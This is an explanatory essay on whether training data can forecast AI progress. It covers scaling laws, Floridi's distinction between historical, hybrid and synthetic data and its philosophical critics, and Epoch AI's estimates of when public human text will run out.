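# Forecasting AI's trajectory from its training data: historical, hybrid and synthetic data

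## How AI systems learn from data, and why data might predict their future

Most artificial intelligence in use today is built with machine learning. Engineers collect examples of a task, and a training procedure adjusts a program until it handles the examples well. These examples are called training data, and they can be scans with a radiologist's diagnosis attached, sentences paired with their translations or, for a chatbot, a large part of the public web. Because a system's abilities depend so much on what it learned from, some researchers have tried to forecast AI by looking at its data. Several have estimated when the supply of human writing will run short. In 2019, the philosopher Luciano Floridi instead asked what kind of data each task offers: records of the world, data that a computer can generate from rules alone, or a mixture.

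### Training and loss

A model is a large mathematical function, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) presented Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and the model's output is gibberish.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the next steps. Software splits a text into tokens, the units a language model reads, which average about three quarters of an English word. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next token and calculates the loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual text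 more probable. Chinchilla's training repeated this cycle hundreds of thousands of times, with a batch of a million or more tokens each time.

The loss has an exact meaning, which is average surprise. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, its surprise is one bit. If it gave that token one chance in eight, the surprise is three bits, and if it was certain and right, zero. (Papers on scaling mostly use natural logarithms instead of bits, which changes the unit and nothing else. Perplexity, another common measure, is the same quantity on a different scale.)

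A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a model with enough parameters can memorise them. Researchers therefore measure the loss on text that they kept out of training. They want to test generalisation, meaning performance on cases that differ from the training data, which gets harder as the differences grow. The training distribution is the whole population of cases from which the examples came, including how often each kind of case occurs. A model that learned from one hospital's chest scans will probably cope with next week's scans from the same hospital, which come from the same distribution. Scans from another make of machine are a harder test, as are scans of children if every training scan showed an adult.

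### Three stages of training

A modern language model usually goes through several stages of training. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Given "The capital of France is", it should put a high probability on "Paris". The text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label it. Chinchilla's pretraining text was about 55% web pages and 30% books, and the rest was news, computer code and a little Wikipedia. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that this simple process produces.

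A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, so it may well respond to a question with four more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Fine-tuning corrects this by continuing the same training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as a few thousand questions with good answers written by people. A law firm could fine-tune a model on contracts in which its lawyers had marked the risky clauses.

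In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and the procedure adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In programming, for example, the model writes a program, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and the score is the share of tests it passes. People supply the problems and a way of scoring, but they don't need to supply any correct programs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, though putting more computing power into pretraining still helps.

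### Compute, and a formula for the loss

Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for making the prediction, and the other four are for calculating the adjustment. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, well over a hundred times as much, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*.

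Anyone with a fixed budget of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues approached the choice by training over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula, or scaling law, to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The researchers estimated the five constants from their results: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

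E is the error that would remain even with a perfect predictor, because no predictor could always tell which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the error from having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in language, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the error from learning from too little text, and it shrinks as the data grow. The total error is the sum of the three terms.

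If a developer doubles the data and changes nothing else, the data term falls by a factor of 2^0.28, or about 1.21, which is a cut of about 18%. Each further doubling cuts what is left by another 18%, so halving the term takes about twelve times as much text. For Chinchilla, the data term is about 0.16 in a total loss of about 1.94, so twice the text would have lowered the total by only 0.03. However, 1.69 of the total is a floor that no training can remove, and 0.03 is more than a tenth of the loss above it.

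The constants are less reliable than the shape of the curve. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their β was about 0.37, which makes the gain from a doubling about 22%. Their constants also make Chinchilla's data term less than half as large as the original constants do. The original fit was off because the fitting software stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and because the paper rounded its figures. The practical advice still held, however. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted the model sizes used in the analysis and found that its main results withstood sizable errors.

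That advice was to train smaller models on far more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers had largely followed that earlier suggestion. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both learned from about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On an exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

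The 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train small models on far more text than this ratio calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. This practice further increases the demand for text.

### Why a forecaster might watch data

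Forecasters usually track three inputs to AI: compute, algorithms and data. The research group Epoch AI keeps a record of over 3,700 models going back to the 1950s, with each model's compute, number of parameters and training data size where these figures exist. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* draws on this record.

Data might help predict AI's future because their supply may not keep pace with the other inputs. If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. A company with enough money can buy more chips but cannot greatly expand the stock of human writing. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace,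 Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes training compute as already growing faster than the supply of high-quality data, with the shortage worst in specialised areas such as mathematics, code and less widely used languages.

If a data shortage stopped D from growing, B/D^β would stop shrinking, and no number of extra parameters could make up for it. With the original constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of about 1.85, compared with 1.94 for Chinchilla itself. A developer could train on the same text for more than one epoch, or full pass through the dataset, but the formula treats every token as new. Lovelace and colleagues note that each further epoch brings less benefit and that too many can do harm, as the model begins to memorise.

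A good objection is that text prediction is only part of what makes a model capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares models with downloadable parameters that reached the same pretraining loss. Their scores on an index of general capability still rose over time, at about half the pace of the best open models (the plausible range is 35% to 75%). Something other than better text prediction was improving them, probably the training that follows pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on the same index nearly doubled in pace from April 2024, roughly when the leading laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning contributed, but doesn't prove it. A forecaster who had counted only the remaining web pages would have had no reason to expect the speed-up.

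This weakens the case for counting tokens more than the case for tracking data in general, because reinforcement learning also needs data, in the form of problems, attempts and scores. Some tasks supply plenty of these and others hardly any.

### How much, what kind, and whether it covers the task

People who say that AI is "running out of data" often treat three questions as one: how much data there is, what kind it is, and whether it covers the task. A dataset can be very large, for example, and still not cover the task.

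Quantity is the easiest of the three to measure and the only one that appears in the formula. A token from a physics textbook adds as much to D as a token from a spam page.

Kinds of data differ in quality, which affects how much data a model should be trained on. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work showing that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the text is better. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that larger datasets would help only if the data were good. Kinds of data also differ in their source, which often determines how much there can ever be. A program with the rules of chess can keep generating games by playing against itself as long as it has computing power, but records of patients with a rare disease accumulate only as people fall ill, however much computing power is available.

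Training data also has to cover what the model needs to learn. A billion games of chess contain nothing about medicine. The web has a huge amount of writing about how to ride a bicycle but almost no record of the small shifts of weight that keep a rider upright, so a model could read all of it and still be unable to help a robot ride one. Average scores tend to hide gaps like these. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in that exam but did worse on four, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic. Some of those tests have only about a hundred questions, so chance may explain part of the difference, and Chinchilla was also the smaller model. Even so, training on more than four times as much text brought no visible gain in college mathematics, while the score in high-school government and politics rose from 84% to 91%.

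A forecast based only on the quantity of data has to treat all these tasks alike. Floridi proposed starting from the kind of data instead, because he thought it shows in advance which tasks AI will master and which will be hard for it. Does the kind of data available for a task predict how well AI will do it?

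## Floridi's 2019 forecast and his three kinds of data

Floridi's *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019) is a short article with two forecasts, one about how AI will work in the physical world and one about data. The second starts from the idea that learning methods are flexible, so the data determine what a system will be good for.

Floridi introduces his classification of data with two medical systems. Researchers trained one on 101.6 million data points from the records of about 1.36 million visits by children to a medical centre in Guangzhou, and it diagnosed common childhood diseases about as accurately as experienced paediatricians. DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London trained the other on 14,884 scans of the back of the eye, and it matched or beat experts at recommending which patients to refer. Floridi takes this as a sign that small, well-curated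 datasets have a future, and adds that if quality matters, so does provenance. He therefore sorts data by the rules that produce them.

### From records to rules

Historical data come from recording rules, meaning that someone observes something and keeps the result. The eye scans, web pages and the moves of past chess games are all historical data.

Abstracting rules remove detail from historical data. A hospital might delete patients' names and replace their dates of birth with ten-year age bands before giving the records to researchers. In the 1990s, people began to call masked records like these "synthetic". Floridi calls them "synthesised" to distinguish them from what he means by synthetic data, because they contain only information that was in the originals.

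Synthetic data in his strict sense have an entirely artificial origin. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given the rules of chess but no human games, and learned by playing against itself. Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, had used a database of grandmaster games.

Hybrid data are new data made with the help of historical data. Floridi illustrates them with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN is a pair of neural networks, a generator and a discriminator, that train against each other. To make pictures of human faces, for example, the generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, which at first looks like static. The discriminator receives a mixture of these pictures and photographs of real people, and estimates the probability that each one is a photograph.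 Training adjusts the discriminator to make better estimates, and adjusts the generator to make pictures that the discriminator rates as more likely to be photographs. If training goes well, the pictures become very hard to tell from photographs.

A little mathematics shows where the generator's knowledge of faces comes from. Let p(x) be how often a picture like x turns up among the photographs, and g(x) how often it turns up among the generator's pictures. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both, its best possible estimate is

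p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

If a type of face is three times as common among the photographs as among the generated images, the best estimate is 3/4, and the generator can improve by producing more faces of that type. It cannot improve further once g equals p everywhere and the best estimate is always one half. The generator is therefore trained to match the distribution of the photographs, even though it never receives a photograph.

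Floridi therefore describes the result as having "a bit of a hybrid nature". He also writes that artificial faces raise no privacy or consent problems while a system is in development. This seems too generous, because somebody still had to collect photographs of real people for the discriminator.

Most machine-learning papers use "synthetic" for anything a model wrote. Floridi would call nearly all of it hybrid, because the model learned from human text. "Generated data" is a convenient name for hybrid and synthetic data together.

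### Chess, football and brain tumours

Floridi argues that whether a task can supply synthetic data depends on its rules. The rules of chess are constitutive, meaning that they exist before any game is played and determine every legal move. A computer that has them can generate any legal game. AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, an average of over 1,300 a second. At that rate, it took less than an hour and a half to pass the roughly 6.3 million games in the Opening Encyclopedia 2018, a selection from the whole history of chess.

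The rules of football are constraining. People kicked balls around before anyone wrote rules, and the rules only limit what players may do. They don't determine where the ball goes, so a program with nothing but the rulebook could not generate a match. Floridi points out that it could still learn from recordings of matches or play a video-game version.

Floridi coins the word "ludification" for turning a process into a game with constitutive rules. When this is possible, he writes, AI will be able to generate its own fully synthetic data and become the best "player" on the planet. He gives the growth of brain tumours as an example of a process that is hard to ludify. Medicine has general theories about tumours, but nobody knows the exact rules by which they develop, and perhaps nobody ever will. A computer therefore can't generate tumours the way AlphaZero generated chess games, so researchers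 need scans of real patients.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The data determine what an AI system can do and how well it does it.
2. Quality matters as well as quantity, and it depends on where the data came from.
3. Synthetic data have great advantages. They are clean, correctly formatted, free of private information and easy to replace, and sometimes they are quicker and cheaper to produce than records.
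4. A computer can generate synthetic data about an activity if the activity has constitutive rules. Where there are only constraining rules, developers have to rely on hybrid data.
5. The best training data are either historical data or synthetic data from the same rules that produced the historical data.
6. Developers can give some activities constitutive rules by ludifying them, but others may resist.
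7. Developers will therefore push towards data that are as synthetic as possible, and AI will succeed most where they can ludify the task.

Floridi qualifies his claims. He says that kinds of rules don't match kinds of data one to one, and that ludification is a matter of degree. A system that learns from brain scans can still outperform experts and find patterns they had missed. He even considers it a great success if researchers can extract enough constraining rules to simulate a process reliably.

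He would also welcome mathematical proofs that whole areas of activity cannot be ludified, since they would show where an approach like AlphaZero's can never work. Such proofs may be hard to get, because mathematicians can prove things only about a precisely described process, and the trouble with brain tumours is that we lack such a description. Proofs seem more feasible where people know the rules but can't make full use of them. For example, meteorologists have good equations for the atmosphere, but small measurement errors grow until a forecast is useless.

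Without some test of this sort, no outcome could show the forecast to be wrong. If developers kept using historical data for a task, someone could always reply that their data were as synthetic as possible.

Floridi returned to the argument in his 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The passages quoted in *Symposium Introduction*, which opens Syndicate's online discussion of the book, differ from the article in two ways. Floridi names health and economics as areas where historical or at most hybrid data may remain necessary. He also writes that AI will become the best player "only when" a process can become a constitutive-rule game, whereas the article said "when".

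That one word changes the claim considerably. The article claims that AI will master any activity with constitutive rules. Monopoly, which Floridi lists among such games, shows why this is risky. Players may trade properties at any price they agree on. A program that practised only against copies of itself would learn what the copies accept, and people may bargain quite differently. It might still beat them, but the rules don't guarantee it. The book claims only that AI won't combine fully synthetic data with unbeatable play in any activity that lacks constitutive rules. This claim makes no prediction about Monopoly, and it is easier to defend but less useful to a forecaster.

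### An older distinction and its critics

Philosophers had debated constitutive rules for decades before Floridi applied them to data. As Hindriks recounts in *Constitutive Rules, Language, and Ontology*, John Rawls distinguished in 1955 between rules of thumb, which sum up past decisions, and rules that define a practice and make certain actions possible. For example, running across a field and sliding into a bag can count as stealing a base only if the game of baseball exists.

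John Searle gave the distinction its usual names in the 1960s. Regulative rules govern an activity that exists without them, as table manners govern eating, while constitutive rules create the activity. Searle credited Rawls with the distinction, although Lorini and Żełaniec, in *Introduction*, find a strikingly similar one in the earlier work of Czesław Znamierowski, a Polish legal scholar. Floridi's "constraining" is close to Searle's "regulative", which Floridi (2020) uses in the abstract of a later version of the article.

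Searle, however, treated football and chess alike, writing in 1969 that the rules of both "create the very possibility of playing such games". He probably meant American football, but the point applies equally to soccer. People could kick balls before football existed and push carved pieces around a board before chess existed, but offside and checkmate both need rules. If Searle is right, both games in Floridi's favourite contrast have constitutive rules.

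Critics have also attacked the distinction itself, and one common objection concerns wording. Searle suggested that constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C", but any rule can be put in this form with a little rephrasing. In *Three ways of misunderstanding the power of rules*, Morin rephrases the rule about driving on the right: not driving on the right counts as an infraction of the road code. He can just as easily rephrase the knight's move in chess as an instruction.

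Morin also argues that every rule is constitutive in a trivial sense. People drove before there was a road code, but nobody could break the code until it existed. He concludes that philosophers should drop the distinction. The sociologist Anthony Giddens raised a similar objection, that a factory rule requiring all workers to clock in at 8 a.m. doesn't define work but does help to define an industrial bureaucracy. Hindriks replies that this uses "constitutive" in a looser sense. He accepts that the difference between the two types of rule is linguistic, but still thinks that constitutive rules reveal something real about institutions.

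Cheating is a problem for the view that rules literally define a game, because on that view anyone who breaks the rules has stopped playing. García-Carpintero, in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, gives the example of Gaylord Perry, a pitcher in baseball's Hall of Fame who is widely believed to have thrown illegal spitballs throughout his career. On the literal view, Perry never pitched in a game of baseball, and his teammates weren't playing baseball either. García-Carpintero proposes that constitutive rules define what players ought to do, so a player can break them and still be playing. He thinks this holds even for chess. Under American tournament rules, an illegal move stands if nobody notices it for ten moves, and the game continues.

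In *Rules and Games*, Kaluziński (2018) comes closest to Floridi's contrast. He agrees with Searle that rules constitute both football and chess, but he thinks they do so differently. Football has a few central rules, such as playing mainly with the feet, and many peripheral ones that players break all the time without ending the match. Almost every rule of chess is central. The football rulebook he consulted had 212 pages, and the chess rulebook had 25.

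Most of this doesn't undermine Floridi's argument, which depends on whether a computer can work out everything that happens from the rules alone, not on a theory of what games are. The rules of chess fix the starting position, the available moves, the position after each move, and the result. The 212 pages of football rules define a goal, but a computer can't use them to work out where a wet ball will land after a tired defender has kicked it. This difference doesn't depend on grammar or on what cheats are doing, though "constitutive" is a slightly misleading word for it.

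Floridi describes constitutive rules as generating all the legal moves, but he plays down their role in determining who won, which the restatement makes clearer. AlphaZero could learn from its games only because the rules did both. A program that knew the rules of the sonnet (fourteen lines, a fixed metre and a rhyme scheme) could produce correct sonnets forever without learning anything from them about writing a good one, because those rules don't determine which sonnets are better.

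### Testing the other steps

The opening claim, that data determine what a system can do, is too strong. Data can limit what a system learns, but they don't ensure that it reaches that limit. The rules of chess and the possibility of playing against oneself had been available for centuries before AlphaZero. DeepMind added a learning method and a great deal of computing power.

Carla Fissardi, who studies semiotics, criticizes the claim that generated data are clean. In *From Synthetic Data to the Reshaping of Approaches to Representation*, on the Blog of the APA, she argues that such data look neutral only because they have no obvious source, but their makers chose what to represent and how. Her main example is facial recognition. Some systems failed to identify Black people accurately because their training data included too few of them, and developers can now fill the gap with artificial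 faces instead of collecting more photographs.

Fissardi defines synthetic data as data that AI systems generate from a real dataset, which makes them hybrid in Floridi's terms. Her objection is strong for such data. A generator trained on few dark-skinned faces has little information from which to make more of them, so the new dataset could be balanced in numbers and still have little variety. The objection hardly applies to AlphaZero's games, which were generated without any dataset. Floridi claims only that hybrid data share some of the advantages of synthetic data, and cleanliness should probably not be one of them.

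A harder problem is that the best kind of data depends on the task as well as on the rules. Floridi treats synthetic data as ideal when they come from the same rules as the historical data, which he says happens by default in any board game. But past chess games also came from human players, whose habits, fears and blunders are in no rulebook. Analysts of AlphaZero's games found its style unlike that of any traditional chess engine, and one compared it to discovering a great player's secret notebooks. Such games are excellent data for a program meant to win. For a program meant to teach nervous beginners by predicting their next moves, 44 million games by AlphaZero are less useful than a few thousand by beginners, because the training distributions are very different even though the rules are the same.

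Ludification also has a drawback, because constitutive rules constrain what people can do. This constraint is central to the philosopher Bernard Suits's theory of games. As Reiland explains in *Constitutive Rules*, Suits held that the rules of a game permit only inefficient ways of doing something. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but that wouldn't be golf. In real work, people usually want the most efficient way, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Anyone who turns surgery into a game has to list the permitted moves in advance, and may leave out the best one.

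Developers can also change an activity to make it fit for AI. In the Syndicate discussion, the legal philosopher Massimo Durante notes that chess is easy to compute partly because the pieces only stand in for rules, so a cork can replace a lost knight. He asks what will happen to politics if governments restructure more and more of society until it is just as easy to compute. In his reply, Floridi agrees that AI exerts a relentless pressure to turn natural environments into artificial ones, and warns that citizens could end up living under constitutive rules they never noticed or agreed to.

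A welfare office might replace its caseworkers' judgement with a points scheme. The scheme is a constitutive-rule game, so a program could generate millions of imaginary claimants and learn to apply it perfectly. But no number of imaginary claimants could show whether the points go to the people who need help. This kind of ludification would fulfil Floridi's forecast even though AI had become no better at the caseworkers' original job.

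AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is an awkward case for the conclusion that AI will succeed most where developers can ludify the task. Its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but a protein, like a tumour, is not a board game. AlphaFold also relied on historical data. As Fissardi mentions, it was possible because scientists around the world had been building a public database since the 1970s, which came to hold the structures of more than 170,000 proteins.

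Language models are a bigger exception. ChatGPT appeared more than three years after Floridi's article, and it had learned mostly from human writing. Conversation has nothing like constitutive rules. In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), Floridi said that people in our age had discovered how much syntax can achieve in tasks they thought required a grasp of meaning. He had hedged his forecast enough to allow for this, since he always accepted that historical data could take AI a long way. But conversation would not have ranked near the top of a list of tasks ordered by how easily they could be ludified.

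### Hard cases

Floridi's categories work well for eye scans and for AlphaZero. Much of what developers now train on is harder to place.

| Data | What goes into them | Kind | What can check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model's rewrite of a web page | A human page and a model that learned from human text | Hybrid | The original page, for accuracy |
| Answers that experts write for pay | Human knowledge | Historical | Other experts |
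| Users' conversations with a chatbot | Human messages and model replies | Part historical, part hybrid | Sometimes the user's next message |
| Simulator footage | Equations, often with measurements or scans | Synthetic or hybrid | Measurements of the real thing |
| A program that passes its tests | Usually a model that learned from human code | Usually hybrid | The tests, for the cases they cover |
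| A machine-checked proof | A model that learned from human mathematics, or a blind search | Hybrid or synthetic | A proof checker, for every step |

The rewritten web page is the easiest to classify as hybrid. It would be hybrid even if the model had written it without a source page, because the model's parameters come from human text. But it doesn't fit Floridi's pairing of hybrid data with constraining rules, because the model learned statistical patterns in English prose and wasn't given rules for writing it. A GAN also learns statistical patterns without being given rules. A better test for hybrid data is whether any record of the world was used to make them.

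Experts' answers are historical data because they record what a person wrote. Unlike with web text, a company that wants ten thousand more answers about organic chemistry can pay chemists to write them. This part of historical data therefore grows with the budget, although people often speak of historical data as a fixed stock. If the chemists use a chatbot to draft their answers, the data can become hybrid without anyone noticing.

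In a chatbot conversation, the chatbot's replies are hybrid data and the user's messages are historical. One could argue that a complete log is all historical, since it faithfully records something that happened. The distinction between replies and messages still matters in practice. When a user writes that the suggested code crashed, the user reports a fact that the model did not supply and might not produce in a thousand more replies.

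How we classify simulator footage depends on how far back we trace its origin. The footage looks strictly synthetic if programmers write the equations of motion and draw every object by hand, but it is hybrid if they scan real streets or measure the grip of real tyres. Physicists arrived at the equations by observing the world, and if that counts as a historical input, almost nothing except games and mathematics is synthetic. It seems more sensible to count records, such as scans and measurements, as historical inputs and to leave out general laws. Even then, the label describes only where the footage came from, not how closely it resembles a real street. This problem doesn't arise with chess, because simulated games follow the same rules as any others and are real games.

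The program and the proof are the hardest cases for Floridi's scheme. The rules of a programming language are constitutive because they determine which programs are legal and what each one does, but they don't determine what people want a program for. Tests specify part of that purpose, though they can miss things. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a program that only stores the three answers will pass.

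A proof checker leaves no such gap in the reasoning, because it examines every step. Suppose a model trained on human mathematics finds a proof that a blind search through all possible proofs would eventually have found too, symbol for symbol. Under Floridi's categories, the proof is hybrid if it comes from the model and synthetic if it comes from the search. Its origin makes no difference to its value as data here, since it is equally correct either way and a system trained on it would learn exactly the same thing.

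Floridi's scheme leaves out rules that can check an answer but can't produce one. It takes a while to find two whole numbers, both greater than one, that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 is right. In principle, a perfect checker can also produce answers if you list every possible answer and keep the ones that pass, but in practice the list is far too long. If a proof is 1,000 symbols long and each could be any of 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 candidates, nearly all of them nonsense.

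Plausible candidates therefore have to come from another source, which for programs and proofs is usually a model trained on historical data from human work. Developers can then use the rules to reject bad candidates. Floridi asks whether an activity's rules can generate data from scratch, so he would classify programming data as hybrid, along with rewritten web pages. But a developer can reject a program that fails its tests, and there is no comparable test for a dull or subtly misleading page. A forecaster would do better to ask separately whether rules can generate the data and whether they can be used to check it. Where rules can only be used to check data, developers still need human writing to train a model that makes good guesses.

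## How much human-made data exists and how far it stretches

Developers need human writing even for tasks where rules can check a model's answers, and the web holds a limited amount of it. The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Epoch AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) published a first estimate in *Will we run out of data?* and replaced it in 2024 with a much larger one of about 300 trillion tokens of public human text. At the rate training sets were growing, they expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

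### From web pages to usable text

The calculation starts with the number of pages on the web, which the researchers estimated from Google's search results because nobody can count them directly. They measured how often each of 100 words appears in a large sample of web pages, then looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, Google's index should contain about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was also 250 billion, but they varied so much that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

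An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Multiplying the central estimates for page size and number of pages, then converting to tokens, gives a total of roughly 440 trillion. The researchers also ran simulations over the full range of each input and got a median of 510 trillion.

Much of this text isn't worth training on. In one experiment, the best results came from a tenth of the original crawl, and adding the rest didn't seem to help. One estimate, based partly on this experiment, is that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text without making their models much worse.

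The last step allows for training on the same text more than once. Using results from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, they judged that repetition could make a dataset worth three to five times its size. With values near the middle of each range, the estimate comes to

510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion

Epoch AI describes the result more loosely as on the order of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct text, and the rest come from counting that text several times.

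The number of pages is probably the least certain input. Google's index does not seem to have grown for a decade, even though people keep writing new pages. Old pages disappear, and Google may also limit the size of its index, so the researchers allowed for growth of 0% to 10% a year. As a check, they estimated that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. Adding up the uploads over the years gives about 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the parts that search engines can't reach.

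### When demand would catch up

In early 2024, the largest training sets of known size held around 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for its Llama 3 models. Datasets for notable language models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year since 2010. If we round this up to 2.5, 15 trillion becomes 37.5 trillion after one year, 94 trillion after two and 234 trillion after three. The time needed to reach 300 trillion is

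log(300/15) / log(2.5) ≈ 3.3 years

which would be spring 2027. The median in the paper is 2028. The same sum gives that date if we start from 10 trillion tokens, as the researchers did, and aim for 400 trillion.

Past growth can't continue forever, because someone has to pay for the computing. Villalobos and colleagues therefore made a second projection from the compute that developers were likely to have. With six FLOP per parameter per token and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of C FLOP calls for a dataset of

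D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as large as the largest run in 2025, would need about 400 trillion tokens. The researchers gave the two projections equal weight, and the 80% interval for their combined forecast runs from 2026 to 2032.

This date depends only weakly on the size of the stock. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling the stock delays the date by only nine months, and a stock ten times as large would last two and a half years longer. So an estimate of the stock that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction still gives a fairly narrow range of dates.

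The date when human-made text runs out also depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters, which developers often push above the Chinchilla ratio of 20 to make models cheaper to run. Raising the ratio by a factor of k with the same training compute means dividing the number of parameters by √k and multiplying the amount of text by √k. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had about 214 tokens per parameter, roughly 11 times the Chinchilla ratio.

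If the largest models were trained with five times the ratio of text to parameters, they would need 2.2 times as much text. That is about one year's growth, so the stock would run out in 2027 instead of 2028. At a hundred times the ratio, they would need ten times as much text, and the stock would run out in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues thought five times was a reasonable guess, since companies usually reserve the most extreme ratios for small models.

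After using all the text, a developer could still make progress for a while by training bigger models on the same dataset. Epoch AI calculates that this could be equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off.

### Text that developers can't use

The estimate covers text that Google can find, whether or not its owners let AI companies train on it. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that publishers in China are adding bans on AI training. If bans or court rulings removed half of the usable stock, the date would move about nine months earlier. The loss in quality could be more serious, because newspapers and book publishers have more reason to refuse than the owners of spam pages.

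A great deal more text isn't public. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments, and that messaging apps hold more than a quadrillion. Using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also be a grave violation of privacy, and no single company could obtain all of it, because rivals own the platforms. The quality is doubtful as well, since routine messages would teach a model very little.

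Shortages are much worse in some languages than in others. Stan cites W3Techs figures showing that 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, compared with 49% in English, 6% in Spanish and 5% in Japanese. If the Chinese share is the same for tokens, the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens include just under seven trillion in Chinese. If a fifth of those are good enough to train on, that leaves about 1.3 trillion tokens before any are repeated, slightly fewer than Chinchilla was trained on in 2022.

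This calculation is very rough, because nobody has a reliable measure of how much of the web is in each language. Villalobos and colleagues cite figures for English's share that range from 20% to 59%. People also write plenty of Chinese that isn't on the open web, but the companies behind WeChat and Douyin, two of China's biggest apps, don't share their data with outside developers. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build training datasets by 2028 for fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and robotics.

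Chinese developers can also train on English text, and much of what a model learns from it, such as chemistry or programming, doesn't depend on the language. Speakers of smaller languages face a harder limit. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one multilingual web collection leaves about 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with five million parameters, 1/14,000 the size of Chinchilla.

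### Pictures, paid experts and machine-written pages

Images and video could add to the supply, but counting them requires converting them into equivalent text tokens. Villalobos and colleagues counted each image and each second of video as 30 tokens, a compromise between an estimate of about three and the hundreds that image software often uses. They estimated that the world's images amount to about 300 trillion tokens and its online video to 1,350 trillion, although multiplying their listed assumptions for video gives about three times that. Even the higher figure would delay the date when the data runs out by only about two and a half years.

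People can increase the supply of video faster than the supply of text. If all seven billion camera sensors manufactured in 2020 recorded for a year, they would produce about a thousand times as much video as is now online. Most of the footage would contain little of interest. It might still teach a model about movement and objects, which text describes badly, but it would do little to improve the model's mathematics.

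Developers can also pay people to produce new data. Villalobos and colleagues dismissed this as a source of bulk text. They calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would write 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

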